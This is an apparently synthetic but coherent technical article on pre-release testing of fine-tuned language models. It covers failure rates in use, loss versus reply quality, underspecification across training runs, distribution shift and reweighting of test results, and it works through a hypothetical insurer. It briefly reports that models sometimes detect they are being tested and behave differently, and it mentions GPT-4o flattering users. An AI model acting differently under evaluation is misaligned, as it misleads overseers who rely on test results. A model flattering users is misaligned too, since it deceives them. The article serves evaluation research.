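# Testing fine-tuned language models before release for distribution shift and rare prompt sensitivity

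## What a test before release has to establish

Developers test a fine-tuned language model before release to measure how often it fails, so that they can decide whether to put it into use. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Companies use it to train a model on their products, their style or which requests to refuse. The developer compares the model being considered for release, called the candidate model, with a baseline model, which is either the one now in use or the same model before fine-tuning. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

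### How a model produces a reply

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it picks a token that marks the end. If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same input yields the same text each time. Most systems instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. In the example, "the" would then come up about one time in three, and everything after it could differ too.

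Decoding parameters are the settings that govern this draw. For example, a low temperature makes the probable tokens more probable, and a high temperature evens out the odds. Each prompt has a distribution of possible replies, and some of them may be failures while the rest are fine.

The user's message is only part of the input. The operator, the company running the service, usually places a system prompt before it, with instructions about role, tone and limits. System prompts can be long; Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. A chat template then wraps the system prompt, user message and reply in fixed text and special tokens that mark which part belongs to whom. The model still receives all of this as one flat sequence of tokens, as *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used Hugging Face software library, explains. The page compares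 two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers. It warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers but gives no figure. The template is therefore part of the release candidate, and testing the weights with a different template is in effect testing a different model.

### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning pairs each prompt with a reference reply and adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of that reply become more probable. The quantity that it pushes down is the training loss,

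$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_M(w_t\mid \text{prompt},\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the tokens of the reference reply and $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives to each, with the prompt and the earlier reference tokens as context. Training averages this over the examples. The loss is the same one that developers use in pretraining, the model's original training on huge amounts of text, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out. The difference is that they leave the tokens of the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce replies and not users' questions.

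In reward-based fine-tuning, the model generates several replies to a prompt, a scorer rates each reply as a whole, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. This requires no reference reply. For mathematics, the scorer can be a program that checks the answer. For tone or helpfulness, it is usually a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies. Lambert calls such a score at best a proxy for the real objective.

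Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, including those not in the training set. A low loss on the training examples therefore doesn't show how the model's behavior has changed on other prompts.

A hypothetical insurer fine-tunes an existing model on 20,000 past support tickets, each containing a customer's question and an employee's answer. That number of tickets is not unusual. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art, although large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. The insurer wants to release the fine-tuned model as a support assistant that will serve a million prompts a day. It tests the model on another 2,000 tickets that it kept out of training, and the model fails on 8 of them, or 0.4%.

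That 0.4% is an offline metric, a score that a developer computes on a fixed test set before any user sees the model. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each reply counts as a failure.

### The failure rate in use

The insurer's decision turns on a different number, the share of failures among all the replies that customers will receive. Written out, this failure rate in use is

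$$R(M)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,s,d)\sim P_{\text{use}}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x,s,d)}\big[F(x,s,y)\big]\Big].$$

In words:

- $M$ is the candidate model together with its chat template.
- $x$ is what the customer sends, including any earlier turns of the conversation.
- $s$ is the system prompt, and $d$ the decoding parameters.
- $P_{\text{use}}$ gives how often each combination of $x$, $s$ and $d$ occurs in use. Its part for $x$ alone is the prompt distribution.
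- $y$ is one reply, which the system draws at random from those the model can produce under $x$, $s$ and $d$.
- $F$ is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it is not.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The inner average is over the model's random replies to one fixed input, and the outer average is over inputs and settings, each weighted by how often it occurs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the inner average the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows a given behaviour. We write it as $p(x,s,d)$, or $p(x)$ where the settings stay the same. They found that many prompts have an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%, even harmful requests that the model usually refuses.

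The formula puts $x$, $s$ and $d$ under one distribution because in practice they go together. Suppose that 90% of the insurer's prompts come through its website and 10% through a portal for brokers, which has its own system prompt and attracts harder questions. If the assistant fails on 0.4% of website prompts and 5% of portal prompts, then

$$R = 0.9\times 0.004 + 0.1\times 0.05 = 0.0086,$$

or 0.86%, and more than half of the failures come from a tenth of the traffic. A test with the website's prompts and settings would have shown 0.4%.

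*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the expected number of queries, which gives 8,600 failures a day for the insurer. The paper presents this as a first-order approximation that assumes independent replies under fixed conditions. The expected count holds without independence, as long as the failure probability matches the traffic. Independence matters when estimating how much the count varies from day to day, because one bad line in a system prompt can cause thousands of failures in an afternoon after a day with none.

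There are failures of which even one is too many, such as giving one customer another's medical file, and for these an average is a poor guide. Jones and colleagues use the probability of at least one failure across $n$ prompts, one reply to each:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big).$$

If each of the insurer's million daily prompts had an elicitation probability of one in a million, the model would produce the behavior once a day on average, with about a 63% chance of producing it at least once on any given day.

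$F$ therefore needs a separate definition for each kind of failure, because a curt reply and a leaked medical file should not be counted together. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated separate rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour for the release of GPT-5.4.

### What an ordinary test puts in its place

The insurer's 0.4% came from a simpler calculation:

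$$\hat R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}G(x_i,s_0,y_i),\qquad y_i\sim M(\cdot\mid x_i,s_0,d_0).$$

Here $m$ is the number of test prompts, $s_0$ is one system prompt, $d_0$ is one set of decoding parameters, and $G$ is the grader's verdict. This formula uses a stand-in for every part of the first one.

| Part of the formula | In use at the insurer | In its test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | whatever customers ask that day | 2,000 tickets from the archive |
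| Wording | however each customer types it | one wording per question |
| System prompt | the website's and the broker portal's | the website's |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0 |
| Replies | a new draw each time a question comes in | one per prompt |
| Verdict | whether the reply was in fact a failure | a grader's label |

Some of these substitutions distort the results more than others. Taking one reply per prompt distorts them least, as long as the test uses the deployment settings, because the average failure rate over many prompts is still correct in expectation. But it can easily miss failures on individual prompts. If a prompt goes wrong in 1% of its replies, three replies to it will all look clean 97% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such failures by running identical prompts repeatedly, even with fixed decoding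 parameters. It concludes that tests with few replies per prompt systematically underestimate risk. That is fair for a single prompt, where such a test usually finds no failures even if some would occur in use, but too strong for the average over a large test set.

Testing more prompts cannot make up for keeping the system prompt and temperature fixed. A thousand more tickets under the website's system prompt would not show how the model behaves in the broker portal. Lambert describes a related problem with published scores, which are hard to compare because laboratories run the same public tests with different prompts and sampling settings and do not fully disclose them.

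The choice of test prompts probably matters most. The US standards institute NIST summarized work on evaluation statistics in its February 2026 *New Report*, which separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Evaluators often report one figure without saying which it is, and two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The insurer needs more than either measure, because even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the archive, and customers may ask other kinds.

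Many safety tests do not try to sample typical prompts. Williams and colleagues describe the usual suites as collections of prompts that developers chose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. These prompts are useful for finding out how a model behaves under stress, but the share of failures on them is not an estimate of $R$ and may be far above it. Williams and colleagues add that a model sometimes infers from a prompt that it is being tested and then behaves differently, which can lower the figure.

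Williams and colleagues freeze each grader's instructions before release and run the same grader on real traffic afterwards, and they caution that the procedure that produces their rates may be imperfect. Small grading errors matter when failures are rare. If the insurer's grader caught every real failure but also flagged one good reply in 200, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would score about 0.6%. The definition of failure can also change the result, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* recomputes its estimates under several definitions. Its test is careful, averaging about 100 replies per prompt, but it uses 90 equally weighted prompts as stand-ins for real traffic, so its projections of failures in use hold only as far as those prompts resemble that traffic.

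### Shifted, sensitive and rare inputs

When a model passes its test and then fails with customers, the input that caused the failure may be shifted, sensitive or rare. These are separate properties, and a tester has to look for them in different ways. People easily confuse them because the complaint sounds the same in each case.

Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts or conditions of the test and those of use. An input is shifted if its share of the prompts in use differs from its share of the test set: $P_{\text{use}}(x)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$. Suppose the insurer starts selling pet policies after closing its ticket archive. Soon 4% of prompts, 40,000 a day, are about vets' bills, but the test set has none. If the assistant handles questions about pets as well as questions about cars, $R$ does not change, so we cannot infer more failures from the shift alone.

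An input is sensitive if rewording or reformatting it, without altering its meaning, changes the model's behaviour. For failures, this means $p(x)\neq p(x')$, where $x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$. For example, a customer who writes "Does my home policy cover water damage from a burst pipe?" gets a correct answer, including the duty to report the damage within 48 hours. Another writes "pipe burst water everywhere am i covered", and the assistant leaves out the deadline. Both styles may be common, and each may be as common in the archive as in use, so sensitivity can occur without rarity or shift. Unlike shift and rarity, sensitivity depends on the model, so another round of fine-tuning can create or remove it even if customers write the same prompts as before.

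A rare input is one with a small $P_{\text{use}}(x)$. Perhaps one prompt in 200,000, or five a day, asks whether a life policy pays out when the insured person has gone missing abroad and no death certificate exists. Even if the insurer drew 2,000 test prompts at random from real use, the test set would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. Jones and colleagues isolate this problem by assuming that test and use have the same distribution. Even then, testing misses failures, because evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts and deployed models process billions a day.

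Common prompts can also cause rare failures. "How do I change my address?" may arrive 3,000 times a day and get a wrong reply once in 10,000 times. Testers can find such a failure by sampling many more replies to the same prompt.

One prompt can have all of these properties, such as a question about an exotic pet in a customer's dialect, but the tests still cannot replace one another. If the insurer doubles its archive sample to 4,000 tickets, the chance of including the missing policyholder rises from about 1% to about 2%, assuming that case is as common in the archive as in use. The sample will still contain no questions about pets, and each question will still appear in only one wording.

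## Why a low loss and a good average score can hide failures

Before release, the insurer has two encouraging numbers: a low training loss and a failure rate of 0.4% on the 2,000 tickets it kept out of training. Both can be correct while the assistant still gives thousands of customers a wrong answer. The argument for this has four parts:

1. The loss measures how well the model predicts reference replies, not how good its own replies are.
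2. Loss and accuracy are averages, and a rare slice (a defined subset of prompts, such as one language or topic) barely moves an average.
3. Many different sets of weights reach the same loss and the same test score but behave differently on other prompts.
4. A test set that the developer splits off from the training data has the same gaps as the training data.

The point about averages follows from arithmetic, and good experiments support the point about weights. It is less clear how much harm comes from measuring the loss on reference text.

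### What the loss measures

The probability that a language model gives to a whole reply $y=w_1,\dots,w_T$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$P_M(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_M(w_t\mid x,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The training loss on one reply is the negative logarithm of this product, divided by $T$. For $N$ prompts $x_i$ with reference replies of $T_i$ tokens each, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, pool all the reply tokens into one average:

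$$L=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P_M(w_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,w_{i,1},\dots,w_{i,t-1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave every reference token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Developers compute the same quantity on held-out examples and call it the validation loss. Perplexity, another common measure, is $e^{L}$.

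The loss is called cross-entropy because of what this average estimates. Take one context $c$, a prompt plus the first few tokens of its reference reply, and let $q(w\mid c)$ be the share of reference writers who would continue with token $w$. The expected loss at that point is

$$-\sum_w q(w\mid c)\log P_M(w\mid c)=\underbrace{-\sum_w q(w\mid c)\log q(w\mid c)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_w q(w\mid c)\log\frac{q(w\mid c)}{P_M(w\mid c)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

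The entropy is large when the insurer's employees phrase things in many ways, and training cannot lower it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the employees', and it is zero only if the two match exactly.

A low loss can hide failures because fine-tuning matches the model to the employees imperfectly, and only in the contexts that occur in the reference replies. A model that matched them in every possible context would write just as they do.

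### Reference text and the model's own text

During training, the model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. In use, it has no reference text and continues from its own output. *RLSR* (2025) describes this training practice, known as teacher forcing, as a limit on how well the model generalizes.

Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe in a house that has stood empty for three months. The reference reply has 100 tokens and begins with "No". The model gives "No" a probability of 70% and "Yes" 30%, and after "No" it predicts the other 99 tokens perfectly. Its average loss per token on this reply is $-\ln(0.7)/100$, or about 0.0036 nats. At a temperature of 1, it will tell three in ten customers who ask this question that they are covered.

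Even if every reply in the archive had this flaw, it would add less than 0.004 nats to the average loss. For comparison, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) offers developers a cheaper training setting that raises the loss by up to 0.003 nats. The three work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a general version of the problem. Its alignment score is the probability, averaged over prompts, that the model's own reply falls in a set of acceptable replies, which is one minus the failure rate. To a first approximation, a change in the probabilities at one token affects this score in proportion to the chance that the model reaches that point in the reply. Early tokens therefore tend to matter more than late ones, but the conventional loss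 weights every reference token equally.

Errors may also build up, because one odd sentence puts the model in a context that its training never covered. Researchers call this exposure bias and disagree about its size. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that the logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the average error per step, but only at 0.40 with a measure of the error that accumulates over generated text. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models continue either reference text or their own generated text. The continuations of reference text were only somewhat better, and the damage did not seem to grow as the text went on, which suggests that accumulated errors are not a serious problem.

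Both experiments used models much older than today's, so current models might give different results. The burst pipe example holds however the dispute is resolved, because the model goes wrong at the first token.

### Averages and rare slices

Suppose that 0.1% of the insurer's prompts are in Polish, and that fine-tuning has broken the model's Polish so badly that every one of these prompts now gets a wrong answer. On a general test where the baseline model scores 95%, accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of a score $a$ on $m$ randomly drawn prompts is

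$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{1000}}\approx 0.0069$$

for a test of 1,000 prompts. That is about 0.7 points, seven times the drop. The insurer would need about 47,500 prompts to bring the standard error down to 0.1 points. There is also a 37% chance that the 1,000 prompts include no Polish at all. In use, at a million prompts a day, a thousand of them get a wrong answer every day.

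The average can even go up. If the same round of fine-tuning raises accuracy on English prompts by half a point, the candidate model beats the baseline by about 0.4 points overall and looks like an improvement. Scoring 50 Polish prompts separately would reveal the failure, but someone has to think of testing Polish beforehand.

The average loss is no more sensitive to rare failures than the average score. If one reply in a thousand were in Polish and the loss on those replies rose from 1 nat to 3, the average would rise by 0.002 nats, or by less if those replies were short. The formula divides by the total number of tokens, so a reply of 300 tokens counts thirty times as much as one of 10. An insurer with a few long complaint letters and many short answers about deadlines would therefore mostly measure how well its model writes complaint letters.

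*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual formulas for predicting test performance from loss assume that the average loss is enough. Its own predictor uses the losses on individual tokens, which at least keeps the information that averaging discards.

### Different models with the same score

The equation $x+y=10$ has many solutions, with different values of $x-y$. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a similar problem in training. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on data from other distributions, and the developer can't use held-out error to choose between them.

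The clearest demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset they were trained on.

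McCoy and his coauthors then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "The doctor visited the lawyer", although both use the same words. On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most models had apparently learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, a shortcut that works well enough on MNLI.

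*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these models. Those that used syntax and those that relied on shared words were in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. Training can end up in either region, and the loss is about equally low in both.

D'Amour and his colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of a larger BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. The MNLI scores again lay within one point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between a model's MNLI score and its HANS score was 0.07, so picking the best of the 100 models on MNLI would have been close to picking one at random for HANS. The correlation was higher, at 0.40 to 0.43, between MNLI scores and scores on sentences with spelling errors. An ordinary test score can therefore help predict performance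 on other inputs, but how much it helps depends on the input.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from the more familiar one in which a wrong rule predicts the training data better than the right one. In that case, every retrained model should adopt the wrong rule and fail in the same way. In their experiments the models failed in different ways, which means that the data did not determine which rule a model learned.

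Some of the variation between runs is noise from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a different task. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would have been about 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. A small difference between runs may therefore not be a real difference between the models. But noise cannot explain the results on HANS, where McCoy's models had a standard deviation of 17 points on the swapped sentences. Chance alone would produce that only if the category contained about five sentence pairs.

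BERT is a small model, and here it chose labels rather than writing replies, but the same pattern appears in recent work on larger models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech in six runs that differed only in the random seed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training corpus, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters three times to reason in Greek. Two runs had nearly the same average accuracy, 76.2% and 76.4%, but one left out the requested answer line in 10% of its replies and the other in 3%. The third run left it out in 41% of its replies, and its average accuracy was lower, at 68.7%. These ranges are rough because both papers used few runs.

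Two models with the same score may also fail on different prompts. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) therefore separately measures how much scores vary between runs and how often the runs agree on individual inputs. If the insurer retrained its assistant with another seed, the assistant might again fail on 8 of the 2,000 tickets, but they could be different tickets.

D'Amour and his colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one set of weights, not to an architecture or a training method. A release decision therefore requires tests of the exact weights that will be deployed. If the insurer retrains next month on the same tickets with the same settings, the old results on unusual prompts will be weak evidence of how the new model handles them.

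### A test set with the same gaps

McCoy and colleagues note that researchers usually make a test set in the same way as the training set, so it measures only how well a model handles new examples of the same kind. The insurer drew its 2,000 test tickets from the same archive as its training examples. That archive has no pet policies, so neither the training set nor the test set has any.

Errors in the archive also end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose employees spent a year telling customers that they had 72 hours to report water damage, when the policy allows 48. The model learns to say 72 hours, and the reference replies in the test set say the same, so a grader that compares the model's answer with the reference marks it correct.

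Splitting the data by something other than chance helps a little. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when OpenAI tested InstructGPT, an early model it had fine-tuned to follow instructions, it took customer prompts only from customers whose prompts it had not used in training. The insurer could likewise hold out the most recent month of tickets to see how well the model answers newer questions, but the test would still cover only questions that reached the archive.

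Another remedy is to build the validation set separately. *SuperValid* (2026) reports that ordinary validation loss is an unreliable guide to capability when the data shift, and replaces the held-out split with synthetic text built from groups of benchmarks. The loss on this text closely tracked the benchmark scores, but this is weaker evidence for the method because the text came from the same benchmarks, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The new validation set would also miss anything the benchmarks don't cover.

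No split of old data can reveal a failure that its designers did not think to measure, such as GPT-4o's flattery of users after OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### When loss and scores disagree

A model's validation loss can get worse while its replies get better. While training InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs, or passes, over about 13,000 prompts with human-written replies. The validation loss was lowest after one epoch and then rose, but the reward model's scores and human preference ratings kept improving with further epochs. OpenAI therefore picked its final model by the reward model's score rather than the loss.

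*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that ordinary language models kept improving on other tests as training continued past the point where validation loss began to rise. When a test offered a right and a wrong answer, the gap between the probabilities the models gave them also kept widening. This suggests that a model can become overconfident about exact wording, which raises the loss, while getting better at telling good answers from bad ones.

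Developers still have reason to watch for a rising loss. O'Neill and his coauthors also saw validation loss worsen after about two epochs, but in their experiments the replies did not improve and the models got worse at following general instructions.

A good score can also mislead. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. In one series, the score after the supervised stage explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Repeating the same examples for more epochs raised the intermediate score, but it also raised the validation loss and reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, so the loss was the better warning sign here. The chance of at least one correct answer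 among many attempts also predicted the final score better than the ordinary score did. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives a reason for this: later training can only build on good replies to which the model already gives some probability, and cross-entropy can be a poor guide to that probability.

The choice of loss can also affect prompt sensitivity. Chatterjee, Bhatia and their colleagues weighted the loss on prompt tokens by $\lambda_p$ and the loss on reply tokens by $\lambda_r$, both between 0 and 1. Conventional fine-tuning sets $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$. They tried 35 combinations on five models and three datasets, which produced 525 fine-tuned models, and evaluated each on five benchmarks. The conventional setting never had the best average. The best combination beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms, although picking the best of 35 settings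 on the same benchmarks would be expected to produce some advantage.

They also tested the models on variants of 5,000 prompts that kept the meaning but introduced spelling errors or changed the wording or format. The conventional loss produced the least sensitive model in only 1 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with this loss made it more sensitive than it was before, regardless of the dataset. Lower weights on the reply tokens consistently reduced sensitivity.

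This is a warning for the insurer, whose assistant left out the 48-hour deadline when a customer worded a question about a burst pipe differently. The conventional loss does not penalize a model for treating two wordings of a question differently. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that conventional fine-tuning left the average probability of the reference replies almost unchanged in most of the models they examined, while the probability of the prompts fell. They suspect that this weakens the models' understanding of instructions, but did not test that explanation separately.

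### What loss and averages remain good for

Many researchers would argue, with good evidence, that loss tracks quality in most runs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted models' performance on other tasks against their validation loss and found that models of several sizes, trained in several ways, all fell on a single curve. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models with a modified training method had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline, although their rankings on the two measures did not quite match. Both papers studied pretraining, where the validation text is broad. Fine-tuning data are narrower, so the link between loss and quality could well be weaker there.

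The results for fine-tuning seem to conflict. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between validation perplexity and accuracy among fine-tuned models. O'Neill and colleagues scored 224 fine-tuned models on four customer tasks and found that models with lower loss tended to give better replies. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38, when they trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, to −0.88, when they trained only a small set of added weights.

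O'Neill and his coauthors probably found a strong link between loss and reply quality because they held the model, the dataset and the training method fixed and varied only the learning rate and batch size. When they pooled nine models from two families before fine-tuning, the correlation was weak (−0.35), because on some tasks the Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse replies. Their data also favour a strong link, since they had refined every training example until it passed the same kind of evaluation that they later used to score the models. Examples from an archive of real tickets might not pass that evaluation.

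More importantly, this evidence links one average to another. Each quality score came from 200 test prompts, and a slice that makes up 0.1% of prompts would have only about an 18% chance of appearing among them. Even a perfect correlation would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model works for customers who write in Polish. The objection is right about typical quality, but it doesn't address rare failures.

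Loss is very good at catching failed training. Of the 1,008 runs that O'Neill and his coauthors planned for their main comparison, 38 failed to beat the original model's loss on held-out data, and all 38 used the highest learning rate. In a smaller experiment, runs that held this rate constant ended with a loss 1.7 to 5 nats above their lowest. A developer can reject such a model without a stress test. A fall in average accuracy from 95% to 85% on the same 1,000 prompts is an equally clear sign of failure.

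The insurer can also use the validation loss to choose between two learning rates for one model without grading thousands of replies for every run. It should not use the loss to choose between a Llama and a Qwen model, or between runs with different token weights. With $\lambda_p=0$, lowering $\lambda_r$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the reported loss even if the model is unchanged.

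## Distribution shift between the test and real use

The insurer's validation loss and its 0.4% failure rate both come from the ticket archive. How well they carry over to customers depends on how the archive differs from what customers will send. With the system prompt and decoding parameters held fixed, the formula for the failure rate simplifies to

$$R=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x),$$

where $P$ is the prompt distribution and $p(x)$ the elicitation probability of a failure. A test result can be wrong for real use because $P$ differs or because $p$ does. The model's weights alone do not determine $p$. It also depends on which replies count as failures, and that can change after the test.

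### How test and use come to differ

In the simplest case, called covariate shift, only the mix of prompts changes. The test contains every kind of prompt that occurs in use, and the right answers are the same. Suppose 2% of the archived tickets are about storm damage, but after a bad autumn 20% of prompts are. If the assistant handles storm damage worse than other subjects, $R$ goes up, even though the assistant answers each question as it did before.

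The right answer can also change while the prompts stay the same, which researchers call concept shift. On 1 July the insurer shortens the deadline for reporting water damage from 48 hours to 24. If 3% of prompts depend on that deadline and the assistant keeps saying 48 hours, the failure rate rises by about 3 percentage points that day. The reference replies in the archive also give 48 hours, so rerunning the old test would show no change.

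Drift is either of these changes spread over time, so that $P$ and $p$ depend on the date. For example, customers who used to type one short question may gradually start pasting in whole letters from their builders. The insurer should compare each month's prompts with the test set, because comparing them with the previous month's prompts can miss a change that happens in small steps.

Finally, the test may lack some kind of prompt that users send, such as the questions about pet policies, so that $P_{\text{test}}(x)=0$ while $P_{\text{use}}(x)>0$. Formally this is an extreme change in the mix, but it needs a different remedy. The insurer can reuse its old grades with new weights for the storm claims, and it has to regrade the old replies against the current policy for the deadline, but it has to collect or write new prompts for pets.

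### Reweighting the test results

To correct for a changed mix, the tester weights each test prompt by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test:

$$\hat R_w=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w(x_i)\,G_i,\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)},$$

where $G_i$ is 1 if the grader marks the reply to prompt $i$ as a failure and 0 if not. This works because the test frequency cancels:

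$$\sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)}\,p(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{use}}(x)\,p(x).$$

Few customers send exactly the same text, so nobody can estimate the frequency of every single prompt. In practice the tester estimates the share of each slice, for instance by sorting a week of prompts by subject. Suppose that a retrained assistant has these results on a test of 1,000 tickets:

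| | Storm damage | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 2% | 98% |
| Share of use | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 10 | 0.816 |
| Failure rate | 15% | 1% |

The plain average is $0.02\times 0.15+0.98\times 0.01=0.0128$, or 1.28%. With the new weights it becomes $0.2\times 0.15+0.8\times 0.01=0.038$, or 3.8%, almost three times as high.

The correction costs precision, because a few heavily weighted prompts now dominate the estimate. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

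$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{20\times 10^2+980\times 0.816^2}\approx 377.$$

The 1,000 tickets give about as much information as 377 prompts drawn from real use. Even 377 is too high here, because the formula assumes that grades are equally noisy in every slice, and they are much noisier in a slice where 15% of replies fail than in one where 1% do. The estimated failure rate depends heavily on 20 storm tickets, about three of them failures, and one more failure among them would raise it by a full percentage point. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, the same as only 140 prompts from real use would give. Grading another 180 storm tickets would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points.

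Reweighting by slice also assumes that the prompts within a slice stay the same. If the archived storm tickets are about roof tiles and the new ones are about flooded cellars, a weight of 10 is applied to a failure rate measured on the wrong kind of ticket.

For prompts that the test lacks, the weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no grades to multiply by it anyway. With pet questions at 4% of use and a failure rate of 0.4% on everything else,

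$$R=0.96\times 0.004+0.04\times r_{\text{pet}},$$

where $r_{\text{pet}}$ is the unknown failure rate on pets. $R$ could be anywhere from 0.38% to 4.38%. If the insurer knows the true shares in use, it will notice that the weights on its test prompts average 0.96 instead of 1. Rescaling them to average 1, a common step, removes this warning. It amounts to assuming that the assistant handles pets as well as it handles everything else.

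### Choosing slices and noticing a shift

People who know the business can write a first list of slices that covers each product, language and channel, long and short messages, and the subjects where a wrong answer would harm a customer most. They can do this before anyone has seen the results, and each slice is named, so a developer can act on it. They tend to miss combinations, such as long messages about joint policies after a divorce.

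Automatic slice discovery looks for those. A program turns each prompt into a vector of numbers so that prompts with similar content lie close together, groups the vectors into clusters, and computes the failure rate in each cluster. Someone then reads the worst clusters to see what their prompts have in common. But a cluster can have a high failure rate by chance. If the insurer's 8 failures fell at random among 50 clusters of 40 tickets each, there would be a 44% chance that at least one cluster contained two or more, a failure rate of at least 5%. The insurer should therefore check any slice found this way on fresh prompts before trusting it.

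Developers can detect a change in the prompts without grading any replies. They mix test prompts with recent prompts from real use and train a classifier on half of them to tell the two sources apart. If the classifier does no better than chance on the other half, it has found no difference. Suppose prompts about storm damage make up 2% of the test and 20% of real use. A classifier that used only this difference would be right 59% of the time. On 1,000 held-out prompts, half from each source, guessing would be right 50% of the time with a standard error of 1.6 points, so a score of 59% would clearly show the shift.

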